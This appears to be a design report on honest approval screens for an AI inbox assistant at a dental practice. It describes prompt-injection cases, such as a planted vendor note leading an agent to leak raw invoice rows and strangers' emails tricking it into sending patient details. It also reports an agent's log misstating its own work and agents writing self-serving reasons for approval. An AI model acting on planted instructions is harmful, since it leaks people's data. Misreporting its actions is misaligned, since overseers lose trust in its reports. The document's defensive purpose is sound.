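On the old Android screen, users had to tap a permission to learn how a malicious app might abuse it, so they could easily miss the information most likely to change their minds. To avoid this, the main approval screen should show any fact that could change a reasonable manager's answer.

The link can lead to the scope's official name, the list of tools, each tool's maker and the date of the last check. Hossain and colleagues also recommend linking each stated consequence to the recorded events that support it, and showing any gaps in the evidence. That would help the manager's IT consultant, or the manager herself if something looked odd. The link needs to lead to real evidence, because Elbitar's participants felt informed by the mere mention of a privacy policy.

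### Who may write the reason

In the picnic example, Alice couldn't tell why an app wanted to book a park. Letting the agent explain its own requests is a risky remedy, because the agent is trying to finish its task and will tend to write a reason that favors approval. A stranger's email could also shape the reason, since the same model reads the email and writes the explanation.

The manager may not realize who wrote the stated reason either. In Elbitar's first experiment, 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had supplied the app's reason, and 57% correctly named the developer. Elbitar suggests putting the app's name in front, as in "{App name} says:". This works only if the system controls the layout.

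The provider's ordinary software should write every factual line on an agent's approval screen from the tool record and the enforced limits, using sentences that a person has checked. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues' screen takes the tool, file and recipient from a separate recorder and never relies on the agent's account of what it did.

The best explanation is often the manager's own instruction. Hossain and colleagues repeat the user's original limits word for word so people don't have to rely on memory. The practice's screen could include "On Monday you asked: fill Thursday's cancelled slot". If the agent adds a reason, the software should keep it short, label it "Written by the assistant" and place it below the facts.

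Providers also benefit when an operator approves a request, because a customer who connects more accounts is less likely to leave. Elbitar proposes that platforms give developers a set of approved phrases and check whether the stated purpose matches what the software does. An office that buys an assistant can't check this itself, but it can ask the provider who writes the approval text and what evidence they use.

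### Which choices to offer

"Allow" and "Don't allow" are often too blunt. The manager may want the assistant to remind patients without letting it write to everyone.

| Choice | Example at the practice | What the designer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Send this reply to Mrs. Patel | The permission ends after one email |
| For this task | Offer Thursday's slot to four patients | Software outside the model decides when the task is over |
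| Until a date | Send reminders until March 31 | The software stops on that date |
| Only these recipients | Email patients in the calendar | The assistant can't add anyone to the list |
| Never | Don't email patients about unpaid bills | The rule covers every tool that could contact them |

Two or three options that fit the request are enough for one screen. It shouldn't offer all five, because a long menu would be hard to compare and some options wouldn't fit. For example, "once" makes little sense for daily reminders.

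*Options, Not Clicks* tests choices that limit the recipient and the content. Its system, ConLeash, describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. If *φ* is the description of a new action and *φ′* is one the user has approved, ConLeash lets the action through without a question only when

*φ* ⊑ *φ′*

This means the new action stays within the approved one on all four counts. If the manager had let the assistant send the price list to patients, the assistant could send it to another patient without asking, but would have to ask again before attaching the appointment book or writing to an outsider.

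Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, compared ConLeash with ordinary "Always Allow" buttons in a study of 16 people. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. The higher rate isn't necessarily worse, because ConLeash's lasting permissions were all limited, while each ordinary one covered everything the tool could do. Before the study, 13 of the 16 had said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. People who want the prompts to stop will press whatever button stops them, so the designer should offer a narrow permission that does this.

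Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and ordinary "Always Allow" permissions caught none. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary, but the ordinary permissions caught none because of how they work.

ConLeash can misjudge an action because it relies on a language model to describe it. It also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". A provider that wants to offer "until March 31" would have to build the expiry separately, since the manager will expect the permission to end on that date.

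Some people will want to set a limit in their own words. Li and colleagues' participants wrote 48 such rules, and ConLeash correctly applied 45. The failures came from vague rules such as "don't touch my photos". In Sharma and Grossman's system, a user can type a request for access to July's calendar, then review and edit the permission the software generates before it takes effect. A non-technical operator would need the software to translate that permission back into plain language.

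#### Making the labels true

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". They found no way to prevent this except by removing access to the tool. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission, but its agent mode used a remote browser with no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

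A manager who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked each time, even though these products change quickly and an unsent draft does little harm. If the software sometimes goes ahead without asking her, the label should reflect that, for example "Ask me unless an automated check rates the action as safe".

### A fair way to refuse

The users Felt and colleagues studied had to accept every permission or give up the app. A bundled request puts an office manager in the same position. If one button covers sending reminders, deleting old email and editing the calendar, a manager who needs the reminders will probably accept the rest. Her approval would then be weak evidence that she wanted the assistant to delete anything. The designer should request each capability separately unless one is useless without the other.

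Layout can also push people towards approval. Elbitar found that websites often emphasize the "Allow" button. Some added an arrow pointing to it, and one explanation disappeared after a countdown. Elbitar didn't measure the separate effect of these features and doesn't call them all deceptive, but none of them helps people understand the request, and a countdown gives them less time to read it.

For the practice, a fair refusal would work like this:

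- "Don't allow" is as large and as easy to reach as "Allow", with the same color and type.
- The software selects neither in advance, and closing the window counts as a refusal.
- The screen describes accurately what she would lose and what would keep working.
- Everything that doesn't depend on the new capability carries on.
- The assistant doesn't repeat the request until something relevant has changed.

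"Maybe later" is a poor substitute for "Don't allow" because it doesn't let the manager give a final no. The screen could offer both if she wants a reminder.

If there is another way to do the job, the screen should mention it. In Elbitar's web data, approval rates were 9 percentage points lower on sites that offered an alternative, such as typing in a location instead of sharing it. A provider might see that as lost approvals, but it may equally be that some people had been approving only because they saw no other way to continue. At the practice, the alternative is for the assistant to write drafts that the front desk sends.

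People can also be too cautious. Wu and colleagues' participants often gave too little access as well as too much. If the manager refuses and the assistant can't finish a task, the software could name the smallest permission that would be enough. Sharma and Grossman's dashboard does this by displaying what is still missing after a denial. The designer should leave this information on the dashboard for the manager to find, since a second pop-up would pressure her to reverse her decision.

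### Plain words, translations and small screens

Yan argues that users mainly struggle to judge consequences from technical names that don't describe them. The designer should therefore leave out "scope", "token" and "OAuth", and write "text messages" instead of "SMS". Simple wording may help older operators in particular, because older respondents in Felt and colleagues' survey tended to understand less.

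Translators need complete sentences, since a phrase assembled from separate pieces may not work in a language with a different word order. They should also know which limits matter, because "patients in the calendar" could easily become "patients", which would change what the manager thinks she is approving. Elbitar's web study covered only English text, so its results on tone may not hold in other languages.

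The order of the items matters more for people using a screen reader, which speaks text aloud for those who can't see it, because they can't glance ahead to the warning. Each button also needs a label that makes sense on its own, such as "Allow email until March 31", because they may jump straight to the buttons.

Phone screens have little room, and Elbitar notes that Android apps seldom place extra material beside an explanation. If the seven items don't fit, the designer should shorten each one before moving any behind a link. The buttons should come after the text, so the manager has to scroll past the worst result to reach them.

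### The practice's screen, before and after

A provider in a hurry might write this:

> **Your assistant is ready to do more!**
>
> To give your patients the best service, I need permission to send email on your behalf and manage your mailbox and calendar. This will save your front desk hours every week. Your data is always safe with us.
>
> **[ ALLOW ALL ]**
>
> Maybe later · Learn more

A more honest screen for sending email would look like this:

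> **Let the assistant send email from the practice's address?**
>
> **Who is asking:** The inbox assistant, supplied by [provider's name].
>
> **What it could do:** Send any message to any email address without checking with you.
>
> **Information and people:** It can already read your inbox and patients' appointments and contact details. Its emails could include any of these.
>
> **What could go wrong:** It could send your patients' details to a stranger.
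>
> **Can you undo it?** No. Nobody can take back an email after it arrives.
>
> **This doesn't let it:** Delete email, change appointments or issue refunds.
>
> **How long:** Until March 31. To stop it sooner, go to Settings, then Assistant, then Email.
>
> **If you say no:** It will keep sorting the inbox, and the front desk can send reminders.
>
> [ Don't allow ] [ Allow until March 31 ]
>
> More details

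| Poor screen | Better screen | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with an advertisement | Opens with a question about email | People may read only the largest text |
| "I need permission" | Names the assistant and its provider | The manager can see who is asking, and the assistant isn't arguing its own case |
| "Send email on your behalf" | "Any message to any email address" | The old wording hid how far the permission goes |
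| Adds the mailbox and calendar | Covers sending only | Reminders don't require the assistant to delete email or change appointments |
| "Always safe with us" | Names the worst plausible result | She can't check a general promise, and it could make her readier to approve |
| Says nothing about undoing mistakes | Explains that nobody can recall an email | She knows to take extra care |
| Gives no end date | Ends on March 31 and explains how to stop sooner | She will have a natural point to reconsider |
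| Promises saved hours | Describes what happens if she refuses | She can compare the real alternatives |
| Large "Allow all", small "Maybe later" | Two equal buttons, one of them a clear no | The layout no longer favors approval |

Two of the new lines depend on work outside the screen. The manager can't set an end date for Google's permission to send, so the provider's software has to stop the assistant on March 31. Somebody also has to check that the route through Settings works. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, couldn't use the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it.

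### How a narrower request changes the text

The better screen describes the request accurately, but the manager shouldn't have to answer it. Approving it would mean accepting that a stranger could obtain her patients' details, and the earlier check blocks the combination that makes this possible. Designers can test a request by writing its worst result in plain words. If no sensible manager would agree after reading that, the provider should change the request before showing it to anyone.

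Suppose the provider's software allows email only to patients in the calendar, sends reminders from a fixed template and holds everything else for the manager's approval. Several lines would change:

| Line | Any address | Only patients in the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Let the assistant send email from the practice's address? | Let the assistant email patients who have an appointment? |
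| What it could do | Send any message to any email address without checking with you | Send standard reminders without checking with you. You approve every other message first |
| Information and people | Emails could include anything from the inbox or patients' records | Reminders include only the patient's own name and appointment. Other messages could include more |
| What could go wrong | It could send your patients' details to a stranger | A reply could include another patient's details if you miss the mistake in the draft |
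| Can you undo it? | No | No |
| This doesn't let it | Delete email, change appointments or issue refunds | Email anyone who isn't in the calendar, delete email, change appointments or issue refunds |

The worst result is now smaller, and the manager can do something about it by reading the drafts.

The designer also has to check who can add appointments to the calendar. If the practice takes bookings online, a stranger could make an appointment under a false name and become a permitted recipient. The provider could prevent this by allowing email only to patients whom the front desk has confirmed. The question on the screen would then be "Let the assistant email patients your front desk has confirmed?"

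## Explaining a dangerous combination to the operator

Suppose the provider hasn't yet narrowed the practice's email request. Its combination check has found that sending email to any address would complete the lethal trifecta, but the manager sees only a request to send email. She approved access to the inbox and the calendar months ago and probably isn't thinking about either now. Willison points out that users create this danger when they combine tools to suit their own needs. If the screen names only the worst result, such as a stolen patient list, she learns of the harm but not what makes it possible, so she can't see that a smaller permission would prevent it.

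*A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* reports that researchers had noticed the same gap in Android, which couldn't convey that some combinations of permissions were far more dangerous than the same permissions separately.

Liccardi, Pato and colleagues tested a remedy in *No technical understanding required*. They scored each app by the number of permissions it had to read personal data, with a score of zero if the app couldn't send data out. They then asked 125 Android users to choose between pairs of apps based on permissions alone.

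In one pair, the first app could read many kinds of personal data but had no internet access. The second could read only three kinds but could send them over the internet. With the ordinary permission list, 45 people chose the offline app and 61 chose the app that could send data, nearly all because they thought it threatened their personal information less. With the score and some highlighting added, 105 chose the offline app. Among the 31 people who said they didn't understand permissions at all, the number choosing the offline app rose from 4 to 24.

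Everyone saw the ordinary lists first, and the researchers used the same score to decide which answers were correct. The result therefore shows that people can follow a marker, but not that they understand the risk. It is still encouraging that lay operators seem able to act on a link between two permissions once software has found it.

Liccardi and colleagues also found that such links can form later. They checked 411,101 apps twice, several months apart, and 20,051 had gone from a score of zero to a higher one.

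### An approved recipient and a forbidden file

A similar problem can arise within a single task. In the auditor case from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the auditor is allowed to receive only summary totals. The agent follows an instruction planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

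The problem isn't visible in the request, because it comes from how the agent made the file. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action permitted by itself completes a workflow the user has forbidden.

They designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The original restriction appears word for word at the top.
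- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a separate recorder, and the software checks again if any of them changes after the review.
- **Compose the consequence.** A statement above the buttons explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and any gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

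The separate recorder matters because an agent can describe its own work incorrectly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent to order a pizza. In one attempt, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart when the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

The Ledger's statement describes the effect of an action without calling it a violation. The reviewer has to compare that effect with the restriction and decide whether the action violates it.

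### Why most of the gain came from the facts

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Twenty people used each of the four screens, and together they made 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% on the plainest screen to 32.5% with a full log and 24.2% with the Ledger, while legitimate approvals slipped slightly. People also understood more on the fuller screens, but had to work harder:

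| Screen | Comprehension | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 57.1% | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 67.9% | 31.6 |
| Limits and a log in time order | 76.7% | 44.3 |
| The Ledger | 81.7% | 43.0 |

The log and the Ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organizing those facts around a consequence. That accounted for 8.3 points of the 30.8-point fall in unsafe approvals, and the other 22.5 points came with the log. So a provider that can't yet write a good consequence statement could still make its screen much safer by showing the original instruction, the exact action and the earlier steps.

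The last step is uncertain because few people took part. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the Ledger. A few unusually careful people in one group could produce that ten-decision gap. After adjusting for task type, length and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval includes zero, so the reorganization may have helped a lot or not at all. They didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

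The Ledger had no visible advantage in cases that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests on each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence can't explain a long chain, and suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation. At the practice, the diagram might be "patient calendar → Thursday list → this email".

A clear summary could also make people too sure of themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each and ended with a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the Ledger than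 with the log, but every statement in that experiment was correct. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to include wrong summaries, to see whether reviewers catch them.

### How software tracks a file's origins

The Ledger can state that a file contains raw invoice rows only if software has kept track of how the agent made it. The recorder notes each time the agent reads, changes, copies or shares something. When the agent writes a new file from several inputs, the new file inherits the origins of all of them. If *L*(*z*) is the set of origins of an item *z*, and the agent makes *z′* from *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

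*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Suppose the practice's assistant builds a list for Thursday from the patient calendar and an insurer's email. The software records both as origins of the list and of any email the assistant writes from it. Both origins stay on record even if the assistant leaves out every phone number, because the software doesn't check which details remain.

Labels can also record who may read something. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a rule that lets an agent send data only if every recipient may read all the sources behind it. If staff and Mrs. Patel may read one appointment, and staff and Mr. Jones may read another, only these readers remain for a message that draws on both:

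{staff, Mrs. Patel} ∩ {staff, Mr. Jones} = {staff}

The software would let the assistant send that message to the front desk but not to either patient. This would catch a mix-up that checking the recipient's address would miss.

Such caution can lead to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. An assistant that reads the whole inbox each morning could reach that point within hours, and the operator would soon ignore a warning that every draft "may contain patient information". Fixed reminder templates slow this down because each reminder then comes from only one patient's record.

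Tracking can also miss connections. Wen (2026) argues in *Ghost in the Agent* that it has to cover paraphrased text, influence on the agent's decisions, and memories that last across sessions. For example, a stranger's email might persuade the assistant to write to a particular patient, even if the message contains none of the email's text. A tracker that checks only for copied text would miss this. Wen's system checks for these links, but it examines records after the agent has acted, so it could help explain a leak but not stop one.

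#### Showing "unknown" as unknown

Sometimes the record is incomplete, perhaps because the agent used a tool that doesn't report what it read. Hossain and colleagues' software therefore classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. Treating missing evidence as safe would falsely reassure the reviewer. If the software called it a violation instead, it would raise an alarm about something nobody had established, and people who saw many such alarms might start to ignore the real ones.

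For the practice, the screen could show "We couldn't check where this attachment came from." The software should then show what it couldn't trace, such as a file that arrived through an unmonitored folder. The manager may know that the front desk put the file there. If she doesn't know where it came from, she has a good reason to refuse.

### How often the tracker is right

A consequence statement can help only if the software finds the consequence. Hossain and colleagues tested the software's detection separately, without volunteers, on 120 harmful actions and 120 matching harmless ones. The software flagged 107 of the harmful actions (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless actions and returned "unknown" for 2.

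As with people, the cumulative cases were harder. The software caught 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the request itself and 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. Removing parts of the system showed what each contributed to that second figure:

| Version of the software | Violations caught that depended on earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 |
| Without file origins | 48 of 80 |
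| Without the user's own restriction | 30 of 80 |
| Without any memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 |

Without the user's restriction, false alarms also rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. General suspicion of sensitive actions worked poorly compared with knowing what this user had forbidden. The practice could write such a restriction when it sets up the assistant, for example "Never send one patient's details to anyone else."

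The 89.2% figure probably overstates how well the software works. The 120 harmful actions were variations on 24 scripted attacks, and the recorder captured everything the agent did. When attacks were adapted to the software, it caught 60 of the 80 cumulative violations, and with incomplete records it caught 51. Records in a real office are likely to be incomplete, because staff also move files by hand.

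### Applying the principles to a grant

Hossain and colleagues tested the Ledger only on single actions, and no experiment described here tested a consequence statement for a new grant to an AI agent. The phone study comes closest, but it compared apps and used a number instead of an explanation. Applying the four principles to grants is therefore an inference:

| Principle | How it might apply to the practice's email request |
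|---|---|
| Restate the intent | Repeat the practice's rule about patient details, and why the manager allowed access to the calendar |
| Bind to the exact request | Show the limits that the provider's software will enforce, and ask again if they change |
| Compose the consequence | Name the old capabilities, the new one and the possible result in one sentence |
| Keep it checkable | Link to the earlier grants, with their dates and a way to change them |

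Before the agent sends report.csv, software can look up where the file's contents came from. But when the manager considers a grant, the emails don't exist yet, so the explanation has to describe what the assistant could do. She may find that easier to dismiss than a warning that a named file is about to go to a named person. The provider can make the explanation more concrete by counting the patients in the calendar and writing "1,800 patients' phone numbers" instead of "sensitive data".

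"Unknown" carries over too. If the provider hasn't established whether a new add-on can send data out, the screen should admit this.

### Three versions of the practice's warning

A vague warning might look like this:

> **Elevated risk**
>
> Letting your assistant send email may put your information at risk. Continue only if you are comfortable with this.
>
> [ Cancel ] [ Continue ]

The manager learns that something could go wrong, but not what or why. The same text would fit an assistant that couldn't see any patient data, so it can't help her tell a dangerous setup from a fairly safe one. She also has to say whether she is comfortable, with no basis for an answer.

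The wording resembles a label from OpenAI, which typically adds guidance. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label marks features with risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. For example, a developer who gives the coding assistant Codex access to the internet sees the label and an explanation of what changes. This is useful for a single feature, but the label is attached to that feature, so it isn't designed to show when permissions an operator granted earlier make a new one more dangerous.

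A technical warning would have the opposite fault:

> **Toxic flow detected**
>
> Adding `gmail.send` to an agent with inbox and calendar read scopes creates a path from untrusted input to external exfiltration of sensitive data.
>
> [ Deny ] [ Grant anyway ]

This wording is accurate and identifies the combination. An IT consultant could act on it, so it belongs behind "More details". The manager would probably recognize "inbox", "calendar" and "sensitive data", and could easily conclude that the assistant has a virus. "Grant anyway" also suggests that the only alternative is to do without email.

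A usable version explains the link and offers a way around it:

> **Choose a limit before your assistant can send email**
>
> Your assistant reads email from strangers and can look up your patients, so if it could also email anyone, a stranger could trick it into sending out patients' details.
>
> ○ **Email confirmed patients only.** It could still send one patient's details to another.
>
> ○ **Write drafts for the front desk to send.** Someone would need to read each draft and check the address.
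>
> ○ **Use a separate assistant for general questions.** It couldn't see this inbox or your patients' records, so it couldn't send reminders.
>
> [ Don't allow email ] [ Use the selected limit ]
>
> See the earlier permissions behind this warning

The sentence includes both old capabilities because the danger arises only when the agent has both. "A stranger could trick it" replaces "prompt injection", and the manager has probably had training about emails that trick staff in much the same way. Each option is listed with its main drawback so that she doesn't mistake the limit for a guarantee.

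The screen has no button for unrestricted email because the provider has already decided to block that combination. The operator can read an explanation of the decision there and choose a replacement.

### Making the alternatives real

The three options follow the methods that Meta suggests for its imaginary Email-Bot. Each one works only if software outside the model enforces it:

| Option | What the provider has to enforce | What the practice gives up |
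|---|---|---|
| Confirmed patients only | A check of every recipient against a list the assistant can't edit | Automatic replies to suppliers and new patients |
| Drafts only | No sending tool for the assistant | The time someone spends reading drafts |
| Separate assistant | No shared accounts, folders or memory | Help with anything that involves a patient's record |

Limiting emails to confirmed recipients suits the practice best, since reminders are the main reason for the request. Drafts suit unusual replies. A separate assistant would need its own address, and patients would eventually write to it about their teeth, so someone would have to keep moving those messages to another inbox.

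Meta also describes a way to separate capabilities within one session. An agent can start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The practice's assistant could look up an insurer's rules online, then compare them with a patient's record after its outside connections are turned off. This would suit research, but not a task that has to end with sending an email.

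If the manager chooses drafts, the origin tracker can help whoever reviews them. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a prompt that displays the action, where its content came from and the suspicious text itself. In its example, the user refuses after seeing that phishing links from a web search are about to go into an email. A draft at the practice could include the line "Uses Mrs. Patel's appointment and an email from an unknown sender". Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the origin of data in approval prompts, using labels that an attacker can't alter.

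Kolluri and colleagues also let the user vouch for a piece of outside text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. That saves effort, but the manager can't easily judge whether an email is safe, because one that looks harmless to her may contain hidden text. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing private data, since whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The practice should leave out both shortcuts.

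### When a warning is the wrong tool

If a thousand offices each received one harmful request and responded like the volunteers who used the Ledger, 242 would approve it. Offices might do worse, because they would see harmful requests far less often than the volunteers did.

Sending each detected violation to a person also wastes some of what the software has found, as it would have with Anthropic's testers. If the software detects 89.2% of harmful actions and people refuse 75.8% of those, the two together stop

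0.892 × 0.758 ≈ 0.68

or about 68%, plus any that people happen to refuse without the software's help. Blocking everything the software flags would stop the full 89.2%.

Hossain and colleagues tested blocking with two small open models. Without blocking, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. When the software blocked both violations and unknowns, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. The agents completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106 of 120. With incomplete records, however, blocking every unknown cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. They suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a description of the missing evidence. The operator then gets a question she may be able to answer, while the software handles the clear violations.

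Enforced rules can also remove the need for many warnings. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a research agent whose software hides strangers' text from the main model unless the model requests it. If the model has read such text and the user hasn't vouched for it, the software stops important actions and asks the user. One version of Prudentia completed 59.1% of a set of office, banking and travel tasks without any human approval, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every important action.

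In separate tests on websites, planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of attempts, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which asked no questions. Those tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which didn't require reading what strangers had written.

Similarly, the assistant can send the practice's reminders from the calendar without opening the inbox. The provider could let it send these without warnings and require approval for any email it writes after reading a stranger's message. The manager would then see approval requests only for replies, where she might notice a wrong answer.

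She would still need to read those replies, because tracking origins doesn't catch ordinary mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues note that their rules can't prevent a model from inventing a fact or misunderstanding a task. An email could use only Mrs. Patel's record, go to her address, and still give her the wrong time.

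## Testing the screen before release

The people who wrote the practice's approval screen can't tell whether it's clear, because they already know what every line means. They need to watch people like the manager use it before any patients depend on her decision. A small team can do this with a scripted assistant, an invented dental practice and a few dozen testers.

### Finding testers

Managers and receptionists from small practices would be good testers. The provider's own staff are easier to recruit, but they know too much about agents, so a screen they find easy may still confuse a receptionist. If a screen confuses even the staff, though, it will probably confuse everyone.

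Yan found suitable people through UserTesting, a paid service, by excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. Each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Signing up shouldn't require technical skill. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings about chatbot risks, required participants to install a browser extension, which may have favored people confident with computers.

Li and colleagues asked candidates how they usually handle permission prompts and how often they choose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts stop. The practice's testers should include some who click quickly, because the customers will too. Asking about these habits after the session is safer, since the questions reveal what the team is measuring.

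### A morning of requests

Each tester reads a one-page brief about the invented practice, then answers 24 requests from the practice's assistant. The brief includes firm rules, such as "Never send one patient's details to anyone else." Without such rules, the team couldn't tell a careless approval from a reasonable difference of opinion. For example, most of Yan's participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which could have been either.

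Two of the 24 requests break the rules. The team can write four pairs of requests, in which the harmful version differs from the harmless one only in the fact that matters:

| Harmless version | Version to refuse |
|---|---|
| Email patients whom the front desk has confirmed | Email any address |
| Send Mrs. Patel her new appointment time | Send Mrs. Patel the same message with another patient's phone number in it |
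| Refund the deposit for a cancelled visit | Refund the deposit for a visit that the patient attended |
| Read the supplier's price list | Read the supplier's price list and the patients' files |

The test software randomly gives each tester the harmful version of two pairs and the harmless version of the other two. One harmful request comes early and the other late. The provider would normally block the "any address" request, but the test includes it to check whether testers read the line that describes how far the permission goes.

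Hossain and colleagues made half the requests in their experiment harmful, and they caution that people who rarely see a violation may behave differently. Two harmful requests in 24 is still more than a real office would see, but making them much rarer would require very long sessions or many more testers.

If the team compares two screens, each tester should see only one. Everyone in *Safety Nudges* spent the first period without visible warnings and the second with them, so any change could also have come from different tasks or growing awareness of the risks.

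### What to ask afterwards

After the last request, the team closes the screen and asks each tester to explain the email permission as if to a new receptionist. This open question should come first, because multiple-choice answers give hints. Fixed questions follow, and testers answer them as if they had approved the email request they saw:

| Question | Confirmed patients only | Any address |
|---|---|---|
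| Could it send a standard reminder tonight without asking you? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it answer a question about a bill without asking you? | No | Yes |
| Could it email someone who isn't a patient? | No | Yes |
| Could it cancel an appointment? | No | No |
| Could you take back an email sent by mistake? | No | No |
| Could it still send email in April? | No | No |
| Show how you would stop it today. | Settings, Assistant, Email | Settings, Assistant, Email |

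If both groups give the same answers to the second and third questions, the wording does not convey the limit. Each question except the last needs a "not sure" option, to separate people who don't know from people who are wrong. For the last question, testers should use a working copy of the settings page, because describing the route is easier than finding it.

### Reading the measures together

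The session produces five measures:

- **Unsafe approval rate:** the share of requests that should be refused but that testers approve.
- **Legitimate approval rate:** the share of harmless requests that testers approve.
- **Correct predictions:** the share of testers who answer each question about the assistant correctly.
- **Decision time:** the median time between the screen appearing and the tester pressing a button.
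- **Confidence against accuracy:** how sure testers are of their predictions, compared with how often they are right.

Any one of these can mislead. Suppose the team tries three screens, and each gets 100 decisions on harmful requests and 100 on harmless ones:

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Routine-looking | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
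| Informative | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

The frightening screen scores best on the first measure only because people refuse nearly everything. A manager who used it would lose the reminders she wanted, and might look for a way to turn the questions off. The gap between the two rates measures how well people tell good requests from bad ones, and it is no larger for the frightening screen than for the routine-looking one. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 37 points on the plainest screen and 62 on the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

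Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when harmful requests are rare. A tester who approves all 24 requests without reading them gets 22 right, or 92%.

Decision time is most useful for spotting testers who can't have read the text. The practice's screen for sending email has roughly 135 words, which would take over half a minute to read at 240 words a minute. A median of five seconds would mean most testers skipped most of it. A long time is harder to interpret, since the tester could have been careful or confused.

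For confidence, testers state how likely they think each answer is to be right. The Brier score summarizes the results:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score partly reflects how many answers were right, so the team should also list the wrong answers that testers felt sure about, because those testers would have no reason to check.

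### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Research on browser warnings shows why the team has to test predictions as well as decisions. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned the message that Google Chrome shows when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. They wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back.

Researchers wrote a short warning text without technical terms and compared it with the texts of four existing warnings, using 7,537 survey responses. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. Respondents chose between a hacker reading the email, the correct answer, and the computer getting malware. Only 37.7% answered correctly with Chrome's old text. With the new text, 49.2% did, about the same as guessing.

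Another question was what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With the new text, 18% correctly chose bank statements, while 65% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. People can overestimate a danger as well as miss it, so the practice's questions need to cover what the assistant can't do.

Felt and colleagues then randomly assigned warnings to users of Chrome's test versions for a month and recorded how often they turned back:

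| Warning | Turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

The new design had a bright blue button for leaving the page and hid the link for continuing behind "Advanced". Nearly all the improvement came from this design. Many more people left the page, but they didn't understand much more about why they should. A team that counted only refusals would have considered the new text a success.

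Steering people this way makes sense for a browser, which can reasonably advise nearly everyone to turn back, but the right answer on an approval screen depends on what the practice needs. Hiding "Allow" would probably reduce legitimate approvals too. If the provider already knows the answer should be no, it can block the request. Felt and colleagues also couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so some people who turned back may have been avoiding harmless websites.

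A test can also make people look more careless than they are. *Alice in Warningland* (2013) recorded more than 25 million real browser warnings and found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, and a quarter of Chrome's. The practice's testers have no patients to protect, so they may approve unsafe requests more often than a real manager would.

### Why "I understood" is weak evidence

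People's reports that they understood the screen and felt in control may not show how well it works, although asking for them would be the simplest test. Yan's participants felt about equally in control whether their approval system blocked more overreach or less, and studies of medical consent show a similar gap between feeling informed and being informed.

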